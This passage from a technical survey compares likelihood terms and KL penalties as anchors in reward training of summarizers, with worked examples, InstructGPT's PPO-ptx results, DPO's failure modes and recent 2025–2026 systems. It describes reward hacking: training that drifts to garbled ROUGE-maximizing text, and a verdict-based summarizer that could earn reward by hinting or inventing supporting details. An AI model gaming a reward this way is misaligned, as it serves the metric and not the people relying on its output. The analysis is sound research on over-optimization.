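Divide by $\gamma$ and write $w = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$ for the weight of the likelihood term relative to the reward. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one summary to another must not help. The gain per unit of probability therefore has to equal the same number, $\lambda$, for every summary that the model uses:

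$$r(y) + w\,\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} = \lambda, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{w\, p(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}.$$

The requirement that the probabilities add up to one determines $\lambda$.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) derives this formula for a forward-KL penalty against a frozen model and, like the 2017 loss, splits the objective into a reward term and an imitation term. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) had already shown that the game-playing program AlphaZero distributes its search over possible moves approximately according to the same formula.

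Both derivations assume that the comparison distribution gives every output some probability, but there are outputs that people never write, so the formula needs one more step. If people never write $y$, the second term of the condition is zero and the gain per unit of probability is $r(y)$. So $\lambda$ cannot be lower than the highest reward, or moving probability to the highest-reward output would still help. If the probabilities that the formula gives to the summaries people do write add up to less than one when $\lambda$ equals the highest reward, all the leftover probability goes to the highest-reward output, even if no human would ever write it.

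Multiplying the condition by $\pi(y)$ and summing over all summaries shows that $\lambda$ equals the model's average reward plus $w$. At the optimum, the average reward is therefore at most $w$ below the highest available reward. For the 2017 weight, this limit is 0.0016, or 0.16 points on the usual ROUGE scale, so in this idealized setting the likelihood term could hardly keep training from maximizing ROUGE.

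For the KL penalty, training maximizes $\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)$. The gain per unit of probability is now $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\rho(y)) - \beta$, and making it equal for all summaries gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The frozen model's probability multiplies everything, so an output with $\rho(y) = 0$ keeps a probability of zero at any reward. A neural network never gives a text a probability of exactly zero, but it can come very close.

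### An example with three summaries

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formulas. Summaries A and B are fluent, with rewards of 0.40 and 0.45, and C is garbled, with a reward of 0.50. Human writers produce A 70 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C never. The frozen model imitates them well but writes C one percent of the time. A and B can also each stand for a group of similar summaries that share the same reward, since the formulas give the same totals.

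| Distribution | A | B | C (garbled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Mixed loss, $w = 0.0016$ | 1.1% | 1.0% | 97.9% |
| Mixed loss, $w = 0.017$ | 11.9% | 10.2% | 77.9% |
| Mixed loss, $w = 0.1$ | 57.8% | 42.2% | 0% |
| Frozen model | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.05$ | 43.7% | 51.6% | 4.7% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.02$ | 11.8% | 62.7% | 25.5% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.3% | 16.8% | 83.0% |

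The first weight is from the 2017 summarizer and the second is from Google's translation system. We can check the mixed results by setting $\lambda$ to 0.50. A then gets $0.7w/0.10 = 7w$ and B gets $0.3w/0.05 = 6w$, which leaves $1 - 13w$ for C, the garbled summary. C's share falls to zero once $w$ reaches 1/13, or about 0.077, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 0.929.

Below that value, the likelihood term is too weak to offset the garbled text's higher reward. At the 2017 weight, the optimum makes A 62 times less probable than in human writing and B 31 times less probable. This raises the likelihood loss by 3.9, or 0.006 after multiplication by the weight, while the average reward rises by 0.083. The table would look almost the same if people wrote C once in 10,000 times instead of never.

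The KL penalty does better in some rows partly because its weight is larger. If $\beta$ were also 0.017, C would get 36 percent, compared with 78 percent under the mixed loss. At 0.0016, C would get nearly everything, so a KL penalty that is too weak fails as badly as a weak likelihood term.

Unlike the likelihood term, the KL penalty depends on how improbable the garbled text is. One percent is a high estimate for C. If a summary contains ten misplaced words, and the frozen model makes each of them 100 times less likely than a suitable word, the whole text is $10^{20}$ times less likely than its fluent counterpart. With $\beta$ at 0.05, it would need an extra reward of 2.3 to become equally probable, which is impossible because ROUGE cannot exceed one. The mixed loss has no comparable protection, because people never write summaries with one misplaced word or with ten, and the likelihood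 term therefore does not distinguish between them. Only their rewards differ.

A KL penalty, however, cannot remove a fault that the frozen model already has. C has the highest reward in the example, so its share never falls below the original one percent, no matter how large $\beta$ is. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related theorem for rewards that only distinguish right from wrong answers. If the frozen model sometimes gives wrong answers, the best model under the penalty does too, whether the KL is forward or reverse. A likelihood term on human text can eliminate C if it has enough weight, because its target is the human text itself rather than a model's imperfect approximation of it.

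### Why the 2017 model did not collapse

Readers rated the 2017 mixed model the best of the three versions, although these formulas predict that it would write mostly garbled summaries. The formulas assume unlimited training and a model that can represent any distribution, and actual training differed from this in several ways.

Paulus and colleagues started the second stage from their best likelihood-trained parameters. REINFORCE can only make a text more probable after the program has sampled it, and a fluent network almost never samples a text with ten misplaced words. The network has to reach such a text gradually, through fragments that each raise the score a little. Paulus and colleagues also used a tenth of the first stage's learning rate. They do not say how many updates the second stage took or how they decided when to end it, so we don't know how far the model still was from the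 optimum. With such small steps, training may well have ended long before the model reached it.

Each training article has one reference, which has a perfect ROUGE score against itself, so no garbled summary can beat it. A network that memorized all 287,113 references could minimize both losses by reproducing them. Garbled text can earn a higher expected reward only when the network cannot predict which of many possible references its summary will be scored against. Words that occur in many of those references are then likely to raise the score, even in fragments.

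The network uses the same parameters for every article and every opening. The optimum in the first mixed row of the table requires it to write garbled text 98 percent of the time and imitate human-written summaries almost perfectly the other 2 percent. In principle, the network could keep the two styles apart by using the preceding words to determine which one to continue. But the 2017 reward-only summary began with normal sentences and broke down later, so both kinds of text had the same openings. Likelihood training on human-written summaries therefore also affects the summaries the network generates.

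Part of the anchoring may therefore come from outside the loss. Not all of it can, because the reward-only model had the same kind of starting point and the same learning rate and articles, yet still wrote fragments. The starting point and the small steps slow the drift towards garbled text, and the likelihood term, or the weaker optimization of ROUGE that came with it, accounts for the rest of the anchoring.

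Later experiments with language models also suggest that reward training can stay near its starting point without an explicit penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with a reward of one for success and zero for failure and no KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on unrelated tests barely changed. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning (likelihood training on example answers) reached similar accuracy only by losing much more of its old abilities.

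Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to training on the model's own samples, which shifts probability among answers it already gives. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and finds that the KL term was not the reason. The comparison with ROUGE is imperfect because a success-or-failure reward does not push the model to change further once an answer is correct, while a summary can almost always gain a little more ROUGE.

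These results also show that a likelihood loss does not always keep a network close to the starting model. It did in 2017 because the network had already been trained on the same references, so the likelihood gradient was small at the start of the second stage and grew as the network moved away. Examples from a different source would have pulled the network away from the starting model from the first update.

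Stopping training early can also replace a KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model reaches a set KL distance from its starting point. In the experiments it describes, a penalty led to a higher proxy reward at the same KL distance, but not a higher true reward.

### Reward-augmented maximum likelihood

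The connection between the two losses and the two directions of KL was known before the 2017 summarizer. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) used it to build the reward into the likelihood loss.

They define a target distribution around the reference $y^*$,

$$q(y \mid y^*) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{r(y,\, y^*)/\tau},$$

in which better-scoring texts are more probable. The temperature $\tau$ controls how far the distribution spreads. At zero, only the reference remains, and minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$ is ordinary likelihood training. At higher temperatures, the program samples an altered version of the reference from $q$ and trains the network to imitate that. Minimizing the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$, is the same as maximizing the reward plus $\tau$ times the model's entropy. Both have the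 same optimum if the model can represent $q$.

In the likelihood direction, the target distribution stays fixed during training and the program does not have to sample from the network. Norouzi and colleagues could therefore start from random parameters, which REINFORCE could not do. Their reward was the negative of the edit distance, which is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to recover the reference. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the nine-word reference "Heavy snow closed the airport and delayed forty flights" has about 950,000 sentences at an edit distance of one, and most of them contain a random word. Even a modest temperature therefore moves most of the probability away from the reference. The best results in speech recognition and translation came from temperatures at which the network rarely saw an unaltered reference.

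This method combines likelihood and reward in a single loss, but it does not keep the model close to fluent text. The target $q$ depends only on the reward, so two texts with equal scores are equally probable even if one is garbled. Maximizing entropy is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy gives every possible text the same probability. In the three-summary example, a temperature of 0.05 would give C a probability of 67 percent, compared with 4.7 percent under a KL penalty of the same strength. Consistent with this, OpenAI's researchers got gibberish in 2019 when they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (2017) also criticizes the target distribution as a heuristic whose behavior researchers had hardly studied.

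### KL penalties as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum under a KL penalty as an updated belief. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the strength of the evidence for it, then rescales the results to add up to one. Here the frozen model $\rho$ is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimum $\pi^*$ is the posterior, or updated belief. A smaller $\beta$ makes the evidence stronger.

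*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) writes out the identity behind this reading. In the notation used here, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on the model in training, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as bringing the model as close as possible to the posterior. The frozen model therefore helps define the target, rather than only slowing progress toward the highest reward.

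Without the KL penalty, the target is whichever text has the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it would be a problem even with a perfect reward, because the model would lose all variety. They cite Paulus and colleagues for an example in summarization. The example fits only loosely, since the 2017 paper reports ROUGE scores and readers' ratings but does not measure variety. The fragments in its summaries also came at least partly from faults in ROUGE, which Korbak and colleagues treat as a separate problem. They concede in a footnote that a summarizer may need only one good summary per article, but list some benefits of keeping a full distribution, such as being able to measure the model's uncertainty.

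The mixed loss does not fit this Bayesian reading. In a Bayesian update, the ratio between the probabilities of A and B depends only on their own priors and rewards, so removing C leaves it unchanged. Under the mixed loss, the ratio also depends on $\lambda$, which the other summaries help to determine. At the 2017 weight, A is slightly more probable than B in the three-summary example, but without C, B would have a probability of 97.8 percent and A 2.2 percent. The mixed loss also gives probability to C, whose prior is zero, which a Bayesian update cannot do.

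### Recent work on the two directions

Textbooks often call forward KL "mode covering" and reverse KL "mode seeking", as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does. A model trained on forward KL spreads its probability over all the main kinds of text in the target, while a model trained on reverse KL may settle on one of them. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that these labels do not carry over well to training with a reward. The direction of the penalty changes the target distribution as well as how the model approaches it. In the conference version, GX-Chen and colleagues show that when the penalty is weak, both directions tend to define targets concentrated on a few outputs. In the three-summary example, most of the probability is likewise on C at $w = 0.0016$ and at $\beta = 0.01$.

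Zhang and Ba show that a forward-KL penalty has the same optimum as a reverse-KL penalty with a transformed reward, $-\beta \log(\lambda - r)$ plus a constant. The transformation keeps the order of the rewards but stretches the differences near the top. If a flawed reward gives its highest scores to bad text, this stretching makes the flaw worse.

The KL direction in a formula can differ from the direction the program optimizes. Zhang and Ba note that GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, estimates reverse KL with an expression whose gradient is that of forward KL. But the program still compares the model with a frozen network, after words the model sampled, so it does not replace a likelihood term on human-written summaries.

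Experiments disagree about which direction works better. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), forward KL made training on human preferences steadier but the final results worse. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also favors reverse KL, for mathematical reasoning in a small language model, and suggests that forward KL kept the output more varied than was useful. But forward KL did significantly better in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), where the comparison distribution was a rough modification of the current model's own predictions and imitating it strictly would have been a mistake. In all three papers, the comparison distribution came from a model rather than human writers, so the experiments test the direction of the KL but not the effect of using human text, the likelihood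 term's other distinguishing feature.

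## Likelihood losses in language-model fine-tuning, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's summarizers of 2019 and 2020 used a KL penalty during reward training but no likelihood term. In 2022, OpenAI added a likelihood term alongside the penalty, because reward training was damaging skills that the penalty did not protect. Other researchers later added likelihood losses to methods that train directly on human comparisons, where they correct a different fault. Some recent summarizers again use word overlap as a reward, but without a likelihood term.

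### Pretraining text in the reward stage

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which had learned to predict internet text, into InstructGPT. OpenAI followed the steps of the 2020 summarization study. Labelers wrote answers for the supervised stage and provided rankings for the reward model. The prompts came from labelers and OpenAI's customers, and included questions and requests for stories and summaries.

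Labelers preferred the new models' answers, but the models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they trained a second set of models, which they call PPO-ptx, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right] + \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\log \pi(z)\right].$$

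The first part is the penalized reward from 2019, with $\beta$ at 0.02. In the second part, $z$ is a passage drawn at random from the data on which GPT-3 was originally trained, and $\kappa$ is 27.8. (Ouyang and colleagues write $\gamma$ for this coefficient.)

The passage $z$ is unrelated to the current input, unlike the reference summary in the 2017 likelihood term. Training on $z$ can preserve a model's general ability to predict text, but it does not teach the model how to answer the prompt.

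In the convention used here, a $\kappa$ of 27.8 corresponds to a mixing weight of 1/28.8, or about 0.035, compared with 0.9984 in 2017. This difference does not make the likelihood term thousands of times more powerful, because the rewards have different units and GPT-3 had already learned from this kind of text. The average gradient of the pretraining loss is zero at its minimum, whatever the coefficient, and grows only as reward training moves the model away from that minimum.

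The gradient from a single passage of pretraining text is noisy, so Ouyang and colleagues used eight passages for every sampled answer, which doubled the training time. When they used four, the loss on pretraining text often kept rising during training.

### Damage that a stronger KL penalty did not repair

The table shows scores for the models with 175 billion parameters when the prompt included a few worked examples. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a paragraph. The supervised model is a separate one that Ouyang and colleagues trained for comparison.

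| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, F1 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, F1 | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French-English translation, BLEU | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

The likelihood term recovered all of the lost performance on SQuAD and about three quarters of it on DROP and in translation. It recovered less when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.53 on DROP, the PPO model 13.08 and the PPO-ptx model 15.23. The supervised model scored only 15.79, so imitating labelers' answers probably caused most of that decline before reward training began.

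Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the likelihood term. Using the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they removed the term and raised $\beta$ in steps to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. The penalty in this test measured divergence from the original pretrained model, whose scores they wanted to regain. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. A likelihood coefficient of 20 or more restored both scores with a much smaller drop in reward.

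The KL penalty and the pretraining likelihood term apply to different inputs. The KL penalty compares the models only on answers to about 31,000 prompts, and more than half of the prompts in the dataset asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The penalty therefore does little to constrain the model on a French sentence or a passage full of statistics. The pretraining data contain many more kinds of text, and Ouyang and colleagues conclude that this breadth was critical.

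"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) did not test a KL penalty on pretraining passages. Such a penalty would penalize differences between the new model's next-word predictions and GPT-3's on the same text that PPO-ptx used. If it worked as well as PPO-ptx, the choice of text would explain the recovered benchmark performance, and the likelihood loss would not be essential.

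The recovery also faded somewhat with longer training. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the small PPO-ptx model for twice as long, its DROP and SQuAD scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

PPO-ptx, which adds pretraining text to PPO, was also less sensitive to the learning rate. Without that text, PPO diverged at every learning rate above a certain value. The developers of Google's translation system had earlier added a likelihood term to stabilize training.

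### Old habits along with old skills

Training on pretraining text can also bring back faults. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave true answers 31 percent of the time with the standard prompt. PPO raised the figure to 55 percent, but PPO-ptx, which adds training on pretraining text, brought it back to 30 percent. At 175 billion parameters the drop was much smaller, from 76 percent with PPO to 71 percent with PPO-ptx, and GPT-3 scored 28 percent.

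A test of social bias shows a similar effect. It presents two versions of a sentence that differ in the group they suggest, for example by naming a hard worker Carl or Jerome, and measures how evenly a model divides its probability between them. The score is one bit for an even split and zero if the model puts all its probability on one version. GPT-3 scored 0.448, 0.430 and 0.410 at the three sizes. PPO lowered the scores to 0.355, 0.361 and 0.326, and PPO-ptx returned them to 0.448, 0.434 and 0.413, which was an improvement in this case because a more even split indicates less bias.

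Labelers' preferences did not change much when Ouyang and colleagues added the likelihood term, and with the KL penalty in place, average ratings hardly varied with $\kappa$. Ratings were more sensitive to the KL coefficient $\beta$, and were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. In this system, the KL penalty seems to have protected the quality of the answers, while the likelihood term protected other skills.

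The study gives almost no evidence about summaries. Its results table lists ROUGE-L scores for CNN/Daily Mail and for Reddit posts, but the two rows contain the same twelve numbers, so at least one row must be wrong. In both rows, the largest PPO and PPO-ptx models differ by less than a point, at 22.7 and 22.0.

### Preferred answers that become less likely

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or sampled answers. It relies on the formula for the best model under a KL penalty. In that formula, the reward determines how far each answer's probability departs from the reference policy, so one can also calculate the reward from the probabilities:

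$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

DPO puts this expression into the usual formula for the probability that people prefer one answer to another. The term with $Z$ is the same for both answers and cancels. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\rho(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\rho(y_l)}\right),$$

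where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.01, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.005 and the rejected one to 0.0005. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, although the preferred answer is now half as likely. The lost probability has moved to answers outside the compared pair. The expected-risk loss that Edunov and colleagues used in 2017 had a related problem because it depended only on the candidates' probabilities relative to each other.

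Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate the danger with an example from earlier work. The example has only three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison, in which a person preferred A to B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reference policy | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| A possible result of DPO | 50% | 0% | 50% |
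| DPO with a likelihood term for A | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as B has a probability of zero, no matter how the rest is divided between A and C. In the third row, the worst answer is five times as common as before, and the average true reward has fallen from 0.675 to 0.5. A likelihood loss on A doesn't leave this division open, because it reaches its minimum only when A has a probability of one. DPO alone could also have produced that result, but nothing in its loss favors it.

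The KL penalty does not prevent the failure, even though DPO starts from a KL-penalized objective. If we calculate rewards from the probabilities in the third row, C gets a higher reward than A, because C's probability rose fivefold and A's rose by a ninth. The model is optimal for those rewards under the penalty, but the data place no limit on the reward for C.

### Scale and direction of the gradient

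Liu and colleagues explain that changing $\beta$ alters only the size of each example's gradient, while a likelihood term also changes its direction. A short calculation shows why this matters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $s(g_w - g_l)$, where $s$ is a positive number that depends on $\beta$ and on how well the model already separates the answers. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the preferred answer changes in proportion to

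$$s\left(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right).$$

This is negative if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is large enough. Both conditions are plausible, since the two answers may share most of their words, and unlikely words produce larger gradients. If $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the expression is $s(1 - 1.6)$, or $-0.6s$. Lowering the rejected answer's likelihood then lowers the preferred answer's too, and since $s$ is always positive, no choice of $\beta$ changes the sign.

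A likelihood loss on the preferred answer, with weight $w$, adds $w \lVert g_w \rVert^2$. At the start of training, $s$ is half of $\beta$, or 0.05 if $\beta$ is 0.1. In this example, the preferred answer becomes more likely once $w$ exceeds 0.03. The required weight depends on how similar the answers are, so a single weight will make the preferred answer more likely in some pairs but not others.

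### The supervised loss as a cautious reward model

Other researchers had already combined a supervised loss with training on comparisons. Liu and colleagues add an argument for why the combination should help. They treat over-optimization as a result of uncertainty about the reward. Comparisons determine the reward only for answers similar to those people have judged, and training can exploit errors in the reward for other answers. They therefore propose training against a pessimistic reward model.

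1. Imagine an adversary who chooses the reward function after seeing the policy. The adversary wants the policy to earn as little as possible compared with a baseline, such as the preferred answers in the data, but also pays a cost for contradicting the human comparisons. The adversary can therefore lower the reward mainly for answers that the data do not cover. The aim is to find the policy that does best under these conditions.
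2. Under mild conditions, reversing the order gives an equivalent problem. One chooses a reward function first, and the policy then adapts to it.
3. For a fixed reward function, the best policy under a KL penalty has a known formula, and its penalized reward is $\beta \log Z$.
4. Replace the reward with $\beta \log(\pi/\rho) + \beta \log Z$, as in DPO. The cost of contradicting the comparisons becomes the DPO loss. In the policy's advantage over the baseline, the terms with $Z$ cancel, which leaves $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_b[\log \pi(y)]$ and a constant, where $b$ is the baseline.

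The last step leaves an ordinary likelihood loss on the baseline answers. Imitating the preferred answers is therefore equivalent to assuming that unfamiliar answers are probably no better. In the three-answer example, the adversary gives C a low reward because no comparison contradicts that reward.

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained model's true reward can fall short of any chosen policy's. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The guarantee requires that the data cover that policy's answers and that human choices follow the assumed probability formula. A likelihood term cannot make a model discover good answers missing from the data.

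They trained two series of chat models with the combined loss. They report that, compared with DPO alone, it greatly reduced the fall in the probability of preferred answers and raised scores on the chat tests MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

This argument does not directly justify the 2017 mixed loss. A program can calculate the exact ROUGE score of any summary, even a string of fragments, so the reward was not uncertain in this sense, although it was a poor measure of what readers wanted. The argument would apply only if the training objective treated readers' judgment as the unknown reward and ROUGE as imperfect evidence about it, and Paulus and colleagues' objective did not.

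### Word overlap as a reward for short advertisements

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SUMMA*, used word overlap to train ByteDance's summarizer for video advertisements. The system writes summaries of up to 40 words so that a search engine can match the advertisements with users' queries. They first trained a two-billion-parameter model by likelihood on summaries that another language model had written, then with rewards on 100,000 videos that experts had summarized.

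The reward is the sum of two scores. One is the BLEU score against the expert's summary. The other comes from Doubao, ByteDance's language model, which judges whether the generated summary covers the expert's main points. The program reduces Doubao's score if the generated summary is longer than the expert's.

Jia and colleagues trained with GRPO, sampling eight summaries of each advertisement. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each summary's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying the reward by 100 therefore no longer changes the update, which removes one difficulty of the 2017 mixing weight. But if the eight rewards differ by only a thousandth of a point, the division still turns those differences into advantages of ordinary size.

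Jia and colleagues also trained a comparison model on the same expert summaries with a second round of likelihood training.

| Training after the first stage | BLEU | ROUGE | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Likelihood on expert summaries | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| BLEU reward | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Doubao's judgment as reward | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Both rewards | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

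With the same experts' work, the BLEU reward did only slightly better than likelihood training, and almost all the improvement was in word overlap. Doubao's judgment raised the semantic score much more but improved BLEU and ROUGE less than likelihood training did. The combination scored best on every measure.

Adding a second reward raised BLEU from 0.44 to 0.48, which is odd because a model fully optimized for BLEU could not improve its score by also pursuing another goal. Training on BLEU alone may have stopped short of the optimum. Doubao's score could have helped distinguish samples with nearly equal BLEU scores. The table also has only one score per model, so chance may have contributed.

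The loss has no likelihood term, and its KL penalty is very weak. With a coefficient of 0.001, making a summary a million times more likely than under the reference policy adds a penalty of only about 0.013, while the rescaled rewards have a standard deviation of one. Doubao's judgment may have done more than the penalty to keep the text readable. Its instructions resembled those for checking the training data, which required summaries to be concise, accurate and smooth to read. If so, the reward includes fluency, as it did in the 2016 captioning system that combined two scores to avoid ungrammatical captions.

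Jia and colleagues had people judge whether the search engine showed relevant advertisements, but did not collect readability ratings. Irrelevant results fell by about five percentage points, and in a two-week test advertising revenue rose by 1.5 percent. A summary packed with brand names and product features can improve search results even if people would find it unpleasant to read, so these gains do not show whether the summaries were fluent.

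### ROUGE without an anchor

Extractive systems can use an overlap reward more safely because they do not generate words. In *LexLattice*, Rittikar and Ramanna (2026) present a system that summarizes European Union laws in 24 languages by selecting whole paragraphs. A frozen language model turns each paragraph into a vector, and a small network with 1.8 million parameters scores the paragraphs.

The first training stage is a form of likelihood training. For each law, a program builds a target list by repeatedly adding the paragraph that most improves the average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, and the network learns to assign that ordered list a high probability. In the second stage, the program samples four selections per law and rewards each with the average of three ROUGE F1 scores. The baseline for each selection is the average reward of the other three. This stage has no likelihood term or KL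 penalty.

| Language and training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, first stage | 54.81 | 24.64 | 36.04 | 73.15 |
| English, with ROUGE reward | 54.96 | 24.57 | 36.57 | 74.28 |
| French, first stage | 58.75 | 28.55 | 27.23 | 77.72 |
| French, with ROUGE reward | 58.62 | 28.67 | 28.78 | 80.49 |

The reward raised ROUGE-L in both languages and hardly changed ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2. BERTScore also rose, by 1.13 points in English and 2.77 in French. In the 2019 experiments by Li, Lei and colleagues, training an abstractive network on ROUGE-L alone lowered BERTScore. It may have fallen there because the network was free to write new text, but the systems and documents in the two studies differ in many other ways, and all of Rittikar and Ramanna's results come from a single random seed.

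The set-up also blocks the easiest ways to exploit ROUGE. The network cannot add a stray "And" because it can only choose paragraphs, and it cannot gain from padding because the program stops at the reference summary's length. During reward training, the program cuts the last paragraph at that limit, so a summary can still end mid-sentence. The limit depends on a reference summary, which would not be available outside a test.

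The first stage had already trained the model indirectly for high ROUGE scores, since the program used those scores to choose the target paragraphs. That probably left less for the reward to improve than in the 2017 experiment, where likelihood training used human-written summaries that were not selected by ROUGE.

### Summaries for other models

In two summarizers from 2026, the reward is determined by the quality of a decision that another model makes after reading the summary. Neither reward compares the summary with a reference.

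*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a system from Meta for detecting misleading advertisements. One model summarizes an advertisement and the web page it links to. A second model reads only these summaries and decides whether the advertisement is misleading. The summarizer earns a reward of one if the decision is correct and zero otherwise, and a KL penalty keeps it close to its pretrained behavior. After three rounds of training both models in turn, the F1 score for recognizing honest advertisements rose from 74.75 to 79.25.

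Ahmed and colleagues had also considered two other rewards, one for the summary's faithfulness to the advertisement and one for its fluency, measured as perplexity under a separate language model. Unlike the 2017 likelihood term, the fluency reward would score the generated summary directly. They gave both rewards a weight of zero because they found that the accuracy reward and the KL penalty were enough.

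They do not support this with fluency ratings or with a model trained without the KL penalty. Each round of reward training lasted only one epoch and changed only a small set of added parameters, which could have protected the text by keeping the summarizer close to its starting point even without the penalty. Faithfulness is a greater concern, because a summarizer could earn the reward by hinting at the right verdict or inventing a detail that supports it. The prompt included an instruction not to make the decision, but the reward did not enforce it.

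Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2026), in *RASPER*, summarize hospital notes for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital or which medications the patient will need. They argue that summaries tuned for fluency often omit the evidence a prediction depends on. They first train the summarizer with a likelihood loss on summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. In the second stage, they train it with a reward that rises as the prediction model's error falls, and only a KL penalty keeps it close to the supervised model.

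The penalty appears in the loss as the average of

$$\log \pi(y) - \log \rho(y)$$

over the summaries that the model samples. This is a correct estimate of the KL divergence, but it is easy to use incorrectly. If a program computes the gradient with the sampled summary held fixed, $\log \rho(y)$ is a constant and disappears. Only the gradient of $\log \pi(y)$ remains, and its average over the model's own samples is zero, for the same reason that a constant reward has no effect on average. The reference policy would then have no influence on training.

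OpenAI's 2019 method avoids this problem by subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, where it multiplies the gradient. Jia and colleagues' loss also avoids it, because the loss includes the ratio $\rho/\pi$, whose gradient depends on the reference policy. Two summarizers can therefore have nominally the same KL penalty even if it keeps only one of them close to the reference policy.

### Side effects of the KL penalty

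A working KL penalty can also preserve faults or create new ones. In *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) studied how the emotional tone of a text changes when a model trained on human preferences summarizes it. They trained models with seven to eight billion parameters on Reddit posts and CNN/Daily Mail articles and tried three values of $\beta$. Sentiment variance measures how much emotional tone varies within a text, so a low value indicates a flat, neutral summary.

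| $\beta$ | ROUGE-L | Sentiment variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41.9 | 0.58 |
| 0.10 | 42.3 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 42.6 | 0.44 |

A stronger anchor to the reference policy raised ROUGE-L slightly, whereas the likelihood term of 2017 had lowered it, probably because the rewards differed. The 2017 reward was ROUGE-L itself, so any anchor interfered with maximizing it. Here the reward came from human preferences, and the reference policy had learned to imitate reference summaries, so staying close to that policy also kept the wording closer to the references.

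Krasitskii and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is the main cause of the flat tone, since it discourages unusual words and many emotional words are unusual. They then reduced the penalty on such words and report that the summaries kept more of the original sentiment at about the same ROUGE-L.

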